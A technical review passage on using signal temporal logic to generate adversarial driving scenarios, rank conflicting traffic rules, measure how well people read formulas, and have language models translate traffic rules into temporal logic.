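$$\forall \pi\,\exists \pi'\,\Bigl(F\,\text{contact}_{\pi} \rightarrow \bigl(G_{[0,t_r]}\,\text{same ego}_{\pi,\pi'} \wedge G\,\text{same B}_{\pi,\pi'} \wedge G\,\neg\text{contact}_{\pi'}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

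For every drive with a collision, there must be another in which the ego vehicle moves identically until $t_r$, B moves identically throughout, and the cars never touch.

The answer depends on which drives the quantifiers cover. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties*, note that earlier methods for checking HyperSTL work on a finite list of signals. Such a list may lack an alternative drive only because nobody simulated it. Their own method searches all the motions that a model of the system allows, but their examples are robots that hide their destination, not traffic. *On Verifying Timed Hyperproperties* (2018) states that a general HyperSTL checker is very difficult to build, especially for systems modelled in proprietary software such as Simulink.

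### Strategies and games

A safe alternative drive can exist even if no driver could have known to choose it. Suppose B straddles two lanes and the ego vehicle is too close to stop. The ego vehicle must pass on the left or the right, and half a second after it commits, B moves fully into one of the lanes. Whichever lane B takes, there is a safe drive in which the ego vehicle passes on the other side. But the ego vehicle has no strategy that guarantees safety, because it must choose before B does.

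Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express the stronger claim. Its operator $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle\,\gamma$ means that the group $A$ has a collective strategy to enforce $\gamma$, as *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) explains. "The ego vehicle can avoid contact whatever B does" is written $\langle\!\langle \text{ego} \rangle\!\rangle\,G\,\neg\text{contact}$. ATL has discrete time and values, but Kharma (2023), in *Model-Checking Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Signal Temporal Logic*, describes a combination of ATL and STL that covers real time and real-valued signals.

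Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *STLGame*, look for such strategies by treating driving as a game over robustness. The ego vehicle's policy $e$ tries to raise the expected robustness of a formula, and the opponent's policy $o$ tries to lower it:

$$\max_{e}\;\min_{o}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\rho(\varphi)]$$

In each round, both players train a policy that does as well as possible against the average of the other's earlier policies. In one experiment, the ego vehicle has 5 seconds to visit two goals while avoiding a danger zone and keeping its distance from an opponent that tries to block it. By the end of training, neither player could gain much by changing its policy. The ego vehicle then satisfied its formula in only 16.7% of drives against opponents it had not trained with, compared with 2.0% for a policy trained only to beat known opponents.

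The game policy is the better of the two but still fails in more than 80% of drives, so a failure against this opponent is poor evidence of a fault in the driving software. Road users rarely do everything they can to cause a collision. *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis* (2025) gives the other agent its own STL formula, which need not conflict with the ego vehicle's. To use this approach, a tester needs a credible guess at what the other driver wants.

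### Owners, readers and the moment of attack

Zeng and colleagues make the weaker claim, based on comparing drives in which the attacker, the vehicle that creates the danger, moves the same way. Their method starts from a seed, a 5-second traffic scene without an attack, and edits the vehicles' paths until they satisfy a specification. The unreacted ego vehicle is the ego vehicle on its original path.

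Each clause of the specification has an owner and a read set. The owner is the one role whose motion the program may change to satisfy the clause. The read set contains the roles the clause may refer to but whose motion the program may not change. For the clause "The ego vehicle stays behind the lead vehicle", the ego vehicle is the owner and the lead vehicle is in the read set, so the program may slow the ego vehicle down but may not move the lead vehicle away.

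One clause defines the attack onset $t^\star$, the moment when the danger becomes observable. For a braking car, this is when it begins a deceleration above 2 m/s² that lasts 0.4 seconds. The ego vehicle then has a reaction delay $\delta$ of 0.6 seconds and must keep to its original path until $t^\star + \delta$, called the release.

A causality check prevents the ego vehicle from reacting to an attack it could not yet have noticed. The ego vehicle's clauses may refer to the attacker only from the onset of the attack. The requirement "more than 5 cm from the attacker from the release to the end" passes the check, but "more than 5 cm from the attacker throughout" fails because it would let the ego vehicle move aside in advance. A clause with a past operator that starts $\kappa$ seconds after the onset and looks back $w$ seconds passes only if $\kappa \geq w$. The check needs only the text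 of the formula, so a program can run it before any simulation.

The clause that defines the onset is allowed to refer only to the attacker, so the onset stays the same whatever the ego vehicle does. But this also prevents the clause from expressing whether a parked van hides the attacker. In the pedestrian specification, the danger counts as observable when the pedestrian steps onto the road, even if the ego vehicle can't see that part of the road.

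A generated scenario is avoidable if at least one ego trajectory meets all these conditions:

- It follows the original path until the release.
- It respects the vehicle's limits on speed, acceleration and turning.
- It touches no other road user, unless another vehicle runs into the ego vehicle from behind.
- It stays on the road.

The original path comes from the seed, so it does not depend on the attack. A driver with a 0.6-second delay would therefore have had time to begin any later deviation.

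### A lead vehicle brakes

The specification for a braking lead vehicle has these main clauses:

| Owner | Reads | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle | nothing else | It does not brake noticeably in the first 0.8 seconds. |
| Lead vehicle | ego vehicle | It brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for 1 second, starting between seconds 0.8 and 2, and the unreacted ego vehicle hits it at second 2.4 or later. |
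| Lead vehicle | ego vehicle, other traffic | It stays on the road, within 0.8 m of the centre of the ego lane and more than 0.3 m from other traffic. |
| Lead vehicle | nothing else | The onset is the start of a deceleration above 2 m/s² that lasts 0.4 seconds. |
| Ego vehicle | lead vehicle | From the release on, it stays more than 0.5 m behind the lead vehicle. |
| Ego vehicle | other traffic | From the release on, it stays in its lane, on the road and more than 0.3 m from other traffic, unless struck from behind. |

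Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s with a gap of 12 m, and the lead vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² from second 1 until it stops. The unreacted ego vehicle would hit it at about second 3.4, so the attack meets its requirement. The onset is at second 1 and the release at second 1.6, when the gap is 11.3 m. From there, the lead vehicle needs another 19.8 m to stop. To stop half a metre short of it, the ego vehicle has 30.6 m and must brake at

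$$\frac{15^2}{2 \cdot 30.6} \approx 3.7 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The ego vehicle can brake at up to 4.5 m/s², so the collision is avoidable. If the initial gap were 5 m, it would have to brake at about 4.8 m/s² to leave the same space. That exceeds its limit, so it could not satisfy its clauses and the monitor would reject the scenario.

### How a safety term cancels an attack

Many generators add up penalties for the attacker and the ego vehicle and adjust both paths to reduce the total. Let $x_B$ and $x_E$ be the two cars' positions along the lane, and let a safety term $\ell$ penalise a small gap $g = x_B - x_E$. Then

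$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_B} = \ell'(g), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_E} = -\ell'(g).$$

The two gradients are equal in size, so the optimiser pushes the lead vehicle forward as strongly as it holds the ego vehicle back. If the attacker moves far enough, the attack disappears and the safety term is satisfied. Ownership prevents this by treating $x_B$ as a constant in the ego vehicle's clauses.

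Another problem remains if the program solves both paths at the same time. The attack should threaten an ego vehicle that has not reacted, but the attacker's clauses would use the path of one that is already responding. When the ego vehicle brakes, the attacker then has to brake harder to stay a threat.

Zeng and colleagues therefore solve for the attacker's path first, assuming the ego vehicle does not react. They fix that path, compute the onset and hold the ego vehicle to its original path until the release. They then solve for the response. At each stage, the program searches for the smallest change to the original path that satisfies the role's clauses. The search uses a smooth lower bound on robustness, but the monitor uses exact robustness to accept or reject the result. After each failed round, the program multiplies the weight of every violated clause by 4.

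### Valid scenarios on nuScenes and CommonRoad

Zeng and colleagues tested cut-ins and braking lead vehicles on scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and from CommonRoad, with 100 cases for each combination. On nuScenes, a diffusion model generated the seeds. On CommonRoad, a motion planner produced the ego vehicle's original path, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

Programs called judges, which share no code with the specification, checked whether each result was valid. They checked that the threat was real, the attack had an onset, the generated ego vehicle avoided a collision, and the attacker stayed on the road and clear of other traffic. The same team wrote the judges and the specifications, so the judges can catch programming errors but not a mistaken idea of what a good scenario is.

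The table gives the share of valid scenarios. All the baselines adjust both vehicles under one objective.

| Method | nuScenes, cut-in | nuScenes, braking | CommonRoad, cut-in | CommonRoad, braking | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-typed specification | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Hand-written penalties with tuned weights | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| All clauses and agents in one soft minimum | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
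| Penalty code written by a language model | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| The same clauses as a plain sum | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Role-typed, without ownership | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Role-typed, both vehicles solved together | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The lead over the hand-written penalties is 0.14 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.18). The attacker's maximum distance from its original path was 14.1 to 19.1 m with ownership and 1.9 to 4.2 m without it. The small movement without ownership is the cancellation expected from the gradients.

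However, a joint objective does not always cancel the attack, since the hand-written penalties still reached a rate of 0.57. Their weights balance the attack against the safety terms, but the tester needs hundreds of runs to find such weights and has to repeat the search for each new kind of scenario. The role-typed method used one set of parameters throughout. Its lead also depends on raising the weights of violated clauses. Without this step, its rate falls by 0.13, to about that of the hand-written penalties. The same step did not help the hand-written penalties, because it strengthened the attack and safety terms together.

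Solving the attacker first adds only 0.05 to the rate of valid scenarios, but the judges are lenient here because they accept a collision as a threat. When the program solved both vehicles together, 41% of the cut-ins collided with an ego vehicle that did not react, although the specification required only an unsafe gap. The specification's own monitor is stricter, and the share it accepted fell from 0.51 with the attacker solved first to 0.32 with both solved together.

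Holding the ego vehicle to its original path until the release did not change the rate, because the judges don't count an early reaction as invalid. Without this hold, however, the ego vehicle deviated before the onset in 87% of 400 CommonRoad attempts made with a different planner.

In everyday use, a tester would have the monitor but not necessarily the judges. The monitor accepted 204 of the 400 results, and the judges considered 203 of these valid. The monitor rejected 81 results that the judges considered valid. The hand-written method doesn't mark its results, so its user receives all 400, of which 43% are invalid.

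The rates apply only to scenes that started without a collision or a departure from the road, a condition that excluded 54% of the CommonRoad scenes in this comparison. They also don't hold at junctions. With the same parameters, the method produced valid scenarios in 13% of attempts with a turning attacker on nuScenes and at most 2% on CommonRoad. For crossing pedestrians on nuScenes, the rate was 15%.

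### Avoidable in hindsight

A weakness of the definition is that the program computes the ego vehicle's response when the attacker's whole path is already fixed, so it can use information that no driver has. If the lead vehicle is going to release its brakes after 1 second, the program can choose to slow the ego vehicle only slightly, while a careful driver would have to prepare for a full stop. The resulting path proves that a safe drive existed, but not that a driver without that information could have chosen it.

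Zeng and colleagues respond with a fixed braking check. The attacker keeps its path, while the ego vehicle keeps its own until the release, then brakes in its lane without steering or using information about what comes next. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios, although in 14 of them the judges had to excuse the ego vehicle for being struck from behind. The check never required braking harder than 2.0 m/s².

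This is a good answer for cut-ins and braking lead vehicles, because the attacker ends up ahead in the ego lane and braking harder than necessary doesn't bring the ego vehicle closer to it. A driver who braked at 2 m/s² should therefore have avoided every attacker within the 5 seconds of the scenario, without knowing how hard the lead vehicle would brake or for how long. The result gives little evidence about crossing traffic, where slowing down can bring two vehicles to the same place at the same time. Braking this way also isn't a strategy in the ATL sense, because the attacker never changes its path in response.

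The perfect result is partly due to mild attacks. Because the program makes the smallest change that works, the lead vehicle brakes just hard enough to cause a late collision with an ego vehicle that does not react. The median response in the nuScenes braking scenarios was a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², far less than the 3.7 m/s² in the worked example.

A tester can ask for harder scenarios by adding a clause that requires the lead vehicle to brake to a standstill and the ego vehicle, which has not yet reacted, to need a deceleration of more than $a$ m/s² at the release to stop behind it. With $a = 4$, the median deceleration needed to avoid contact rose to 2.0 m/s² and the maximum to 4.0 m/s². The number of valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64 out of 100 because fewer attacks are both that severe and still avoidable.

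*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a quicker test. It labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in a window before it, the ego vehicle had at least 5 m of space to the side or more space ahead than

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 6.5} + 1.5 \text{ m}.$$

At 15 m/s, the required space ahead is 18.8 m. In the worked example, where the gap is 12 m, the collision would fail this part of the test, although the ego vehicle could have avoided it by braking at 3.7 m/s². The formula ignores the distance that the lead vehicle covers while stopping. Conversely, if the ego vehicle had 20 m of free road just before B swerved in 2 m ahead, the collision counts as avoidable, although there was nothing to react to at that moment. The paper's search method found collisions of which between 40% and 84% were avoidable by this test, depending on the driving system and the set-up. These shares can't be compared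 with the results of Zeng and colleagues.

### From a description to a scenario

A tester can also describe a scenario in ordinary language and have a language model draft the specification. A type checker then looks for unknown predicates, ownership errors, violations of causality, attacks that the original scene already contains, and physically impossible thresholds. It returns any errors to the model for up to three rounds of repair. In a test with six language models, the checker rejected 111 of 698 first drafts. Those 111 drafts gave 3 valid scenarios when run unchecked and 15 after repair.

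NHTSA lists 37 types of situation that precede crashes. Zeng and colleagues could express 16 of them with the available maps and recordings, and obtained at least one valid scenario for 11. These 11 types account for 46.9% of all crashes.

That percentage overstates the coverage, because a whole type counts as covered after one success. Only 38 of the 304 attempts were valid, and four of the 11 types had a single valid attempt. Collisions with a stopped lead vehicle contribute 16.4 percentage points, but all the valid scenarios of this type came from one recorded scene. Many attempts failed because a drafted clause kept a crossing or turning attacker on the ego vehicle's own road.

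Each of these scenarios has a single attacker. In a small trial, a second vehicle had to drive beside the ego vehicle during the cut-in and block its escape. The method succeeded in one of ten cases. Even then, the blocker did not change the response, because the specification already required the ego vehicle to stay in its lane.

### Testing and training planners

If a scenario is avoidable, a collision with the attacker points to a weakness in the planner. The table shows the percentage of drives in which planners caused a collision or left the road, both on 100 generated scenarios from each collection and on the same scenes without the attack.

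| Scenes | Planner | With attack | Without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 6% | 0% |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 17% | 2% |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 13% | 3% |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 18% | 4% |

Failure rates also depend on how severe the tester made the attack. Among the nuScenes braking cases that were valid with $a = 4$, Flow Planner failed in 42% of the harder scenarios and 13% of the default ones.

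Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned Diffusion Planner on its original training data plus generated scenarios, using the generated ego path as the example to imitate. The test set contained 616 critical scenarios. Progress is the distance the planner covered on the same scenes without the attack, as a percentage of the recorded driver's distance.

| Added training data | Failures in critical scenarios | Change in progress (percentage points) |
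|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – |
| The scenes without the attack | 40.5% | +1.3 |
| Role-typed scenarios | 34.0% | −1.1 |
| Role-typed, ego vehicle keeps 1.5 s behind | 26.7% | −3.7 |
| The same, with harder braking attacks ($a = 4$) | 24.2% | −4.2 |
| Hand-written penalties, 1 s behind | 28.2% | −2.6 |
| Hand-written penalties, 1.5 s behind | 21.7% | −4.5 |

The comparison with "none" is biased towards the generated data, because the team chose test scenarios partly on whether the original or the replay-trained planner failed or came close to the attacker. The comparisons among generated data sets don't have this problem, and in those the hand-written penalties did better than the role-typed scenarios, even on test scenarios that the role-typed method had generated.

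The difference comes mainly from the distance that the ego vehicle keeps in the training examples. A collision counts as avoidable if some path stays at least half a metre from the attacker. In the default examples, the ego vehicle's smallest following distance was typically 0.84 seconds. Requiring 1.5 seconds cut failures by about 7 percentage points under the same attacks, and raising the distance in the hand-written penalties from 1 to 1.5 seconds cut them by a similar amount. The more cautious planners also travelled a shorter distance in ordinary traffic.

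## Conflicting requirements and agreement with human judgement

In Austin, a scooter rider fell from the bike lane onto the road just ahead of a Waymo car. The car swerved into the lane to its left and almost reached the oncoming traffic. *ScenicRules* points out that the car could not follow both the rule to stay in its lane and the rule to avoid the rider.

If a tester joins these rules with "and", the verdict is "violated" whether the car swerves or hits the rider. Robustness can even rank the collision above the swerve. If the car stays in its lane and the simulator stops with the car overlapping the rider by 0.1 m, the joint formula scores −0.1. If the car instead swerves 1 m over the line, the formula scores −1. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar objection to true-or-false verdicts, with the example of a car that briefly exceeds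 the speed limit to avoid an obstacle.

### Weights, strict order and rulebooks

One remedy is to multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. If contact has a weight of 50 and each second outside the lane has a weight of 1, the swerve gets a much lower total penalty than hitting the rider. But hitting the rider would then get a lower penalty than a detour that spends a minute outside the lane. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) write in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and that people easily misinterpret them.

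A strict order, also called a lexicographic order, compares two drives on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only if they tie. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying in the lane, a drive with a collision is always worse than one without, however long the second spends outside the lane. However, even a tiny difference on the top rule overrides every rule below it. If the top rule is clearance to pedestrians, a drive that falls 49 cm short of the required distance ranks above one that falls 50 cm short, even if it crosses into oncoming traffic to gain the extra centimetre.

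A strict order also requires ranking every pair of rules, even clearance on the left against clearance on the right. Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoid this by ranking rules only partially, so two rules can have equal priority or no ranking relative to each other. However, this makes some drives incomparable. If one drive passes too close to a car on the left and another too close to a car on the right, the rulebook may not determine which is better.

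None of these methods supplies the priorities. Mehdipour and colleagues give an example that puts clearance to pedestrians ahead of staying in lane, and staying in lane ahead of the speed limit, but note that there is no consensus on how far autonomous vehicles should follow such rules.

### Scores and priorities in *ScenicRules*

*ScenicRules* formalises 19 driving objectives. Fourteen have STL formulas, and the other five (lane keeping, lane centring and three measures of comfort) are quantities to minimise. None of the formulas specifies an order of events or a deadline for responding to another road user, and the benchmark gets its detail from scores and priorities rather than temporal operators.

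Each objective has a violation score, which is higher for worse violations. For clearance rules, the score is the largest shortfall in metres. Other scores differ from robustness in order to reflect severity.

| Objective | Violation score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | kinetic energy the ego vehicle loses plus kinetic energy the other person gains | Faster impacts score higher. |
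| Stay on the drivable area | area of the car outside it plus the squared distance to it, at the worst moment | The score keeps rising after the whole car has left the road. |
| Stay on the correct side | area of the car on the wrong side, added up over time | Longer violations score higher. |
| Speed limit | square of the largest excess | Doubling the excess quadruples the score. |

Unlike robustness, the collision score reflects impact speed. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 80 km/h scores about 256 times as high as one at 5 km/h if the cars and the type of impact are the same. The drivable-area score needs its distance term to measure how far the car has gone. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide has 8.1 m² outside the road whether it is 2 m or 10 m away. Adding the squared distance gives scores of 12.1 and 108.1.

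Scores like these also need checking. In the published list, the rule on time to collision with other vehicles has a score based on acceleration, apparently copied by mistake from the rule on slowing down for pedestrians.

*ScenicRules* sorts its 19 rules into seven groups and ranks the groups, because there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to order 19 rules but only 5,040 strict orders of seven groups. The default order is safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, predictability to other road users and precautionary measures, with progress and comfort at the bottom. A user can change the order to suit the situation, for example by ranking progress above road compliance for an ambulance on duty.

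*ScenicRules* summarises a whole drive in one number, the error value. Each rule has a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules with lower priority, and the error value is the sum of the weights of all violated rules. In the benchmark's example, "no collision" ranks above three other rules and has a weight of $2^3 = 8$. The next rule has a weight of 4, and the left and right clearance rules, at the bottom, have a weight of 1 each. A drive that violates "no collision" and "right clearance" has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9, while one that violates everything except "no collision" has an error value of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. With these weights, violating a rule always adds more to the error value than violating all the rules below it.

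The error value ignores the size of each violation, so a gentle bump and a high-speed crash count the same. It also ranks rules that the rulebook leaves unranked. If rule A has two rules below it and rule D has none, A gets a weight of 4 and D a weight of 1, even if the rulebook's author deliberately left them unranked.

### Agreement with people's preferences

*ScenicRules* compares its default order with people's judgements in the Reasonable Crowd dataset, which contains 92 traffic situations, each with several possible drives. Annotators compared the drives in pairs, and a statistical model turned their votes into a consensus preference for each pair. *ScenicRules* leaves progress and comfort out of its comparison because of limitations in the data.

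The rulebook preferred the same drive as the consensus in 80.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. An earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree reached 78.4%, and a random forest trained on the preferences reached 82.3%. These differences are small compared with the variation between test runs, so the rulebook does about as well as the trained models even though it doesn't learn from the data.

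*ScenicRules* attributes much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, because the typical annotator agreed with the consensus only about 84% of the time. But a rulebook could agree with the consensus more often than that, because individual differences partly cancel out in the consensus.

Some of the disagreement has a clearer cause, which is that the clearance rule measures only distance, regardless of whether the ego vehicle or a pedestrian closed the gap. In one situation, several pedestrians walk close to the ego vehicle. The default order favours a lane change to increase the clearance, but most annotators wanted the car to stay on course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

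Choosing a separate order for each situation raised the agreement to 86.0%. Safety-critical rules stayed at the top, so there were 24 possible orders of the other four groups. The orders were apparently chosen using the same preferences that were then used to measure agreement, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

### How thresholds and definitions change the result

Suppose the ego vehicle must stay at least 2 m from vehicles on its left. In drive A, it comes within 1.2 m of one for one second. In drive B, it is 1.6 m from one for five seconds. By default, *ScenicRules* scores a drive by its largest shortfall, but it also tests a version that adds up all the shortfalls. With one sample per second, the scores are as follows.

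| Required clearance | Largest shortfall, A | Largest shortfall, B | Total shortfall, A | Total shortfall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

With a threshold of 2 m, both drives violate the rule. B scores better on largest shortfall, but A scores better on total shortfall. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 m makes B comply and reverses the ranking on total shortfall, so B scores better on both measures.

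On the Reasonable Crowd data, switching to the total changed only six preferences. Changing other definitions had a larger effect. By default, the whole car must be on the correct side of the road. Checking only its centre changed 69 preferences and lowered agreement with people from 81.0% to 79.0%. A third variant used the ego vehicle's heading instead of its future path to decide which vehicles are ahead, left or right. This changed 23 preferences, but in 251 cases a different rule decided the comparison. A developer who wants to know why one drive is better would therefore often get a different answer, although agreement with people barely changed.

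Tuning the thresholds to match people's preferences raised agreement from 80.9% to 81.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between test runs. Such preferences therefore provide little basis for choosing a threshold, even though the threshold determines which drives fail.

### Failures in two driving agents

*ScenicRules* tested two simple driving agents, a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The agents drove in 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accident scenarios based on Californian collision reports. For each scenario, a falsifier chose 30 versions. The error values in the table are on a scale from 0 (no rule violated) to 1 (all rules violated).

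| Scenarios | Rule-based: drives with a violation | Rule-based: average error value | Learned: drives with a violation | Learned: average error value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

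The share of drives with a violation means little by itself, because the objectives include comfort and a slightly rough drive can count as a violation. The error value is more informative. In near-accident scenarios involving only vehicles, both agents broke some rule in almost every drive, but the rule-based planner's average error value was nearly twice as high, so it broke more rules or more important ones.

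The benchmark also separates different failures in the same scenario. In one scenario, the ego vehicle drives straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left. In one version it fails to yield and collides, and in another it swerves, avoids the collision and leaves the road. A single formula that combines all the rules would report both drives as violations.

### Planning when rules conflict

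Halder and colleagues built a planner that applies STL rules in strict order of importance. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the ego vehicle can pass only by leaving the lane. A strict order is hard to optimise because, in general, no single score can reproduce it for continuous values. The planner therefore assigns each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combines the levels into one binary number, with the most important rule in the leading digits.

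Suppose there are three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions, return to the lane, and make progress. If each rule has a level from 0 to 3, the combined score is 16 times the first level plus 4 times the second plus the third.

| Drive | Collision | Return to lane | Progress | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| waits behind the vehicle | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
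| passes quickly and stays out of the lane | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| hits the vehicle | 3 | 0 | 3 | 51 |

An ordinary solver can minimise this score. Dividing violations into levels also stops a one-millimetre violation of the top rule from overriding every other rule, since drives at the same level count as equal. But the levels introduce new thresholds that someone has to choose.

Wu and Lyu (2026) object in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* that a fixed order prevents trade-offs from depending on the situation. In their example, the ego vehicle must make way for an ambulance, never cross a double yellow line and keep a minimum clearance from obstacles. In a narrow lane, no manoeuvre may satisfy all three rules. A planner that must satisfy all of them then finds no solution and stops, which blocks the ambulance.

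Their method keeps some rules strict, such as the vehicle's physical limits, and gives every other rule $\varphi$ an allowance $\delta_\varphi \geq 0$:

$$\rho(\varphi) \geq -\delta_\varphi$$

It then looks for the smallest total allowance that makes a solution possible. If the ambulance needs another 0.6 m, the ego vehicle could cross the line by 0.6 m, give up 0.6 m of clearance, or do 0.3 m of each. These options have the same total, so a second step compares their consequences, including the probability and severity of a collision and the vulnerability of the people involved. It discards any option for which another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, but someone still has to choose among those that remain.

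The total allowance is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1, so a metre over the centre line counts as much as a metre of lost clearance or 1 m/s above the speed limit. The total could still be useful for testing. If the smallest total is zero, the ego vehicle could have satisfied every rule in the predicted traffic, so a violation points to a fault in the driving software. If it is above zero, the ego vehicle had to break at least one rule, and the tester should ask whether it chose the right one.

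### How well people understand formulas

Ranking rules sensibly requires knowing what each one permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can tell what an STL specification permits. Their 62 participants included 13 familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a grid-based game of capture the flag, together with an STL specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

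On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Participants preferred specifications in English to raw formulas or decision trees, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy.

The kind of mistake participants made matters more for testing than their average accuracy. They tended to accept specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

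Halder and colleagues reply that, in practice, either experts write the specifications or programs derive them from data. Expertise helped only modestly in the experiment, and participants familiar with formal methods were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's accuracy by making them work through examples. The 55 participants only had to decide whether a specification guaranteed a win, so guessing would give 50%. Before answering, two groups had to draw three winning paths to call a specification valid or one losing path to call it invalid. One of these groups also received feedback on whether its paths satisfied the specification. The group with feedback scored 67%, the group without it 66%, and a control group that drew no paths 62%. The differences were not significant, and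 drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths did not satisfy the specification.

One participant imagined the robot was trying to get caught, and checked whether the specification would prevent it. A falsifier does the same check and can do it more thoroughly. Even Reimann and colleagues, who are trained in logic, found it useful to check their formulas against generated drives. Hurley and colleagues also suggest generating drives that only just satisfy a specification and showing them to the people checking it.

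People do better at some other tasks, such as describing behaviour they want to see, which is easier than spotting everything a formula allows. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic used an interface to read and write temporal-logic queries about a driving agent. They did well, although some confused "behind" with "in front of" and others ignored constraints on what happened between two events.

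### Translating traffic rules with language models

If few people can write formulas, a language model could translate the rules instead. One early system, NL2TL (2023), is a general translator from English to temporal logic. *TR2MTL: LLM based framework for Metric Temporal Logic Formalization of Traffic Rules* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) describes another, designed for traffic law. TR2MTL gives the model a list of permitted operators and two worked examples, then asks it to translate a new rule step by step. With GPT-4, TR2MTL translated rules from German law and the Vienna Convention with 72.91% accuracy, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

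One of the worked examples shows how a formula can be grammatically correct but have the wrong meaning. The rule requires a driver to use the turn signal for $t$ seconds before overtaking. The example translates it as "if the ego vehicle overtakes, then $P_{[0,t]}$ turn signal". By the paper's own definition, $P$ only requires the signal to have been on at some moment in that period, so a single blink is enough. The correct operator is "historically":

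$$G\bigl(\text{overtake} \rightarrow H_{[0,t]}\,\text{turn signal}\bigr)$$

A parser accepts both versions, and a type checker like Zeng and colleagues' would too, because the formula is well formed even with the wrong operator.

Language models are now the most common approach to such translation, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) tested seven Qwen models on 500 requirements for driver assistance, warehouse vehicles, drones and smart homes. The best model translated 89.0% correctly on the first attempt. This result isn't directly comparable with TR2MTL's, because these requirements did not come from traffic law.

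Ye and Yin argue that better models alone won't remove the remaining errors, because people often leave out a threshold or a time limit. In their method, a program translates each formula back into English, and the user accepts it or explains what is wrong. For the requirement that a blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes", one model produced "eventually closed". The program translated this as the blind being closed at some point in the next 300 seconds, which exposed the mistake, and the model replaced "eventually" with "always".

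In tests where another language model played the user, this feedback raised the accuracy of the four strongest models to between 98.0% and 99.2%. Experts checked 634 of the accepted formulas and found 629 correct. In a separate trial with real users and 40 requirements, people accepted a formula from these four models in 92.5% to 100% of sessions, but acceptance does not show that the formula was correct. The models needed the explanations to improve this much. When told only that a formula was wrong, the two strongest models tested this way stayed between 88% and 90% accurate.

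Some evaluations allow several attempts without such feedback. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models*, had six models translate 15 software requirements five times each, and checked the meaning of all 450 formulas by hand. One of their measures is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of $n$ attempts are correct, this is

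$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If a model writes the correct formula in two of five attempts, one attempt drawn at random from the five has a 40% chance of being correct, and a draw of three has a 90% chance of including at least one correct formula. The higher figure is useful only if someone can recognise the correct formula among the three. Agreement between attempts doesn't establish that a formula is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

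Translating a formula back into English helps its author notice when it differs from what they meant. It helps less when the author has overlooked something. For example, a formula requiring a car to "stop within 5 seconds" for a school bus would translate back into the same sentence, and an author who had not considered that the car might stop and then drive on would probably accept it.
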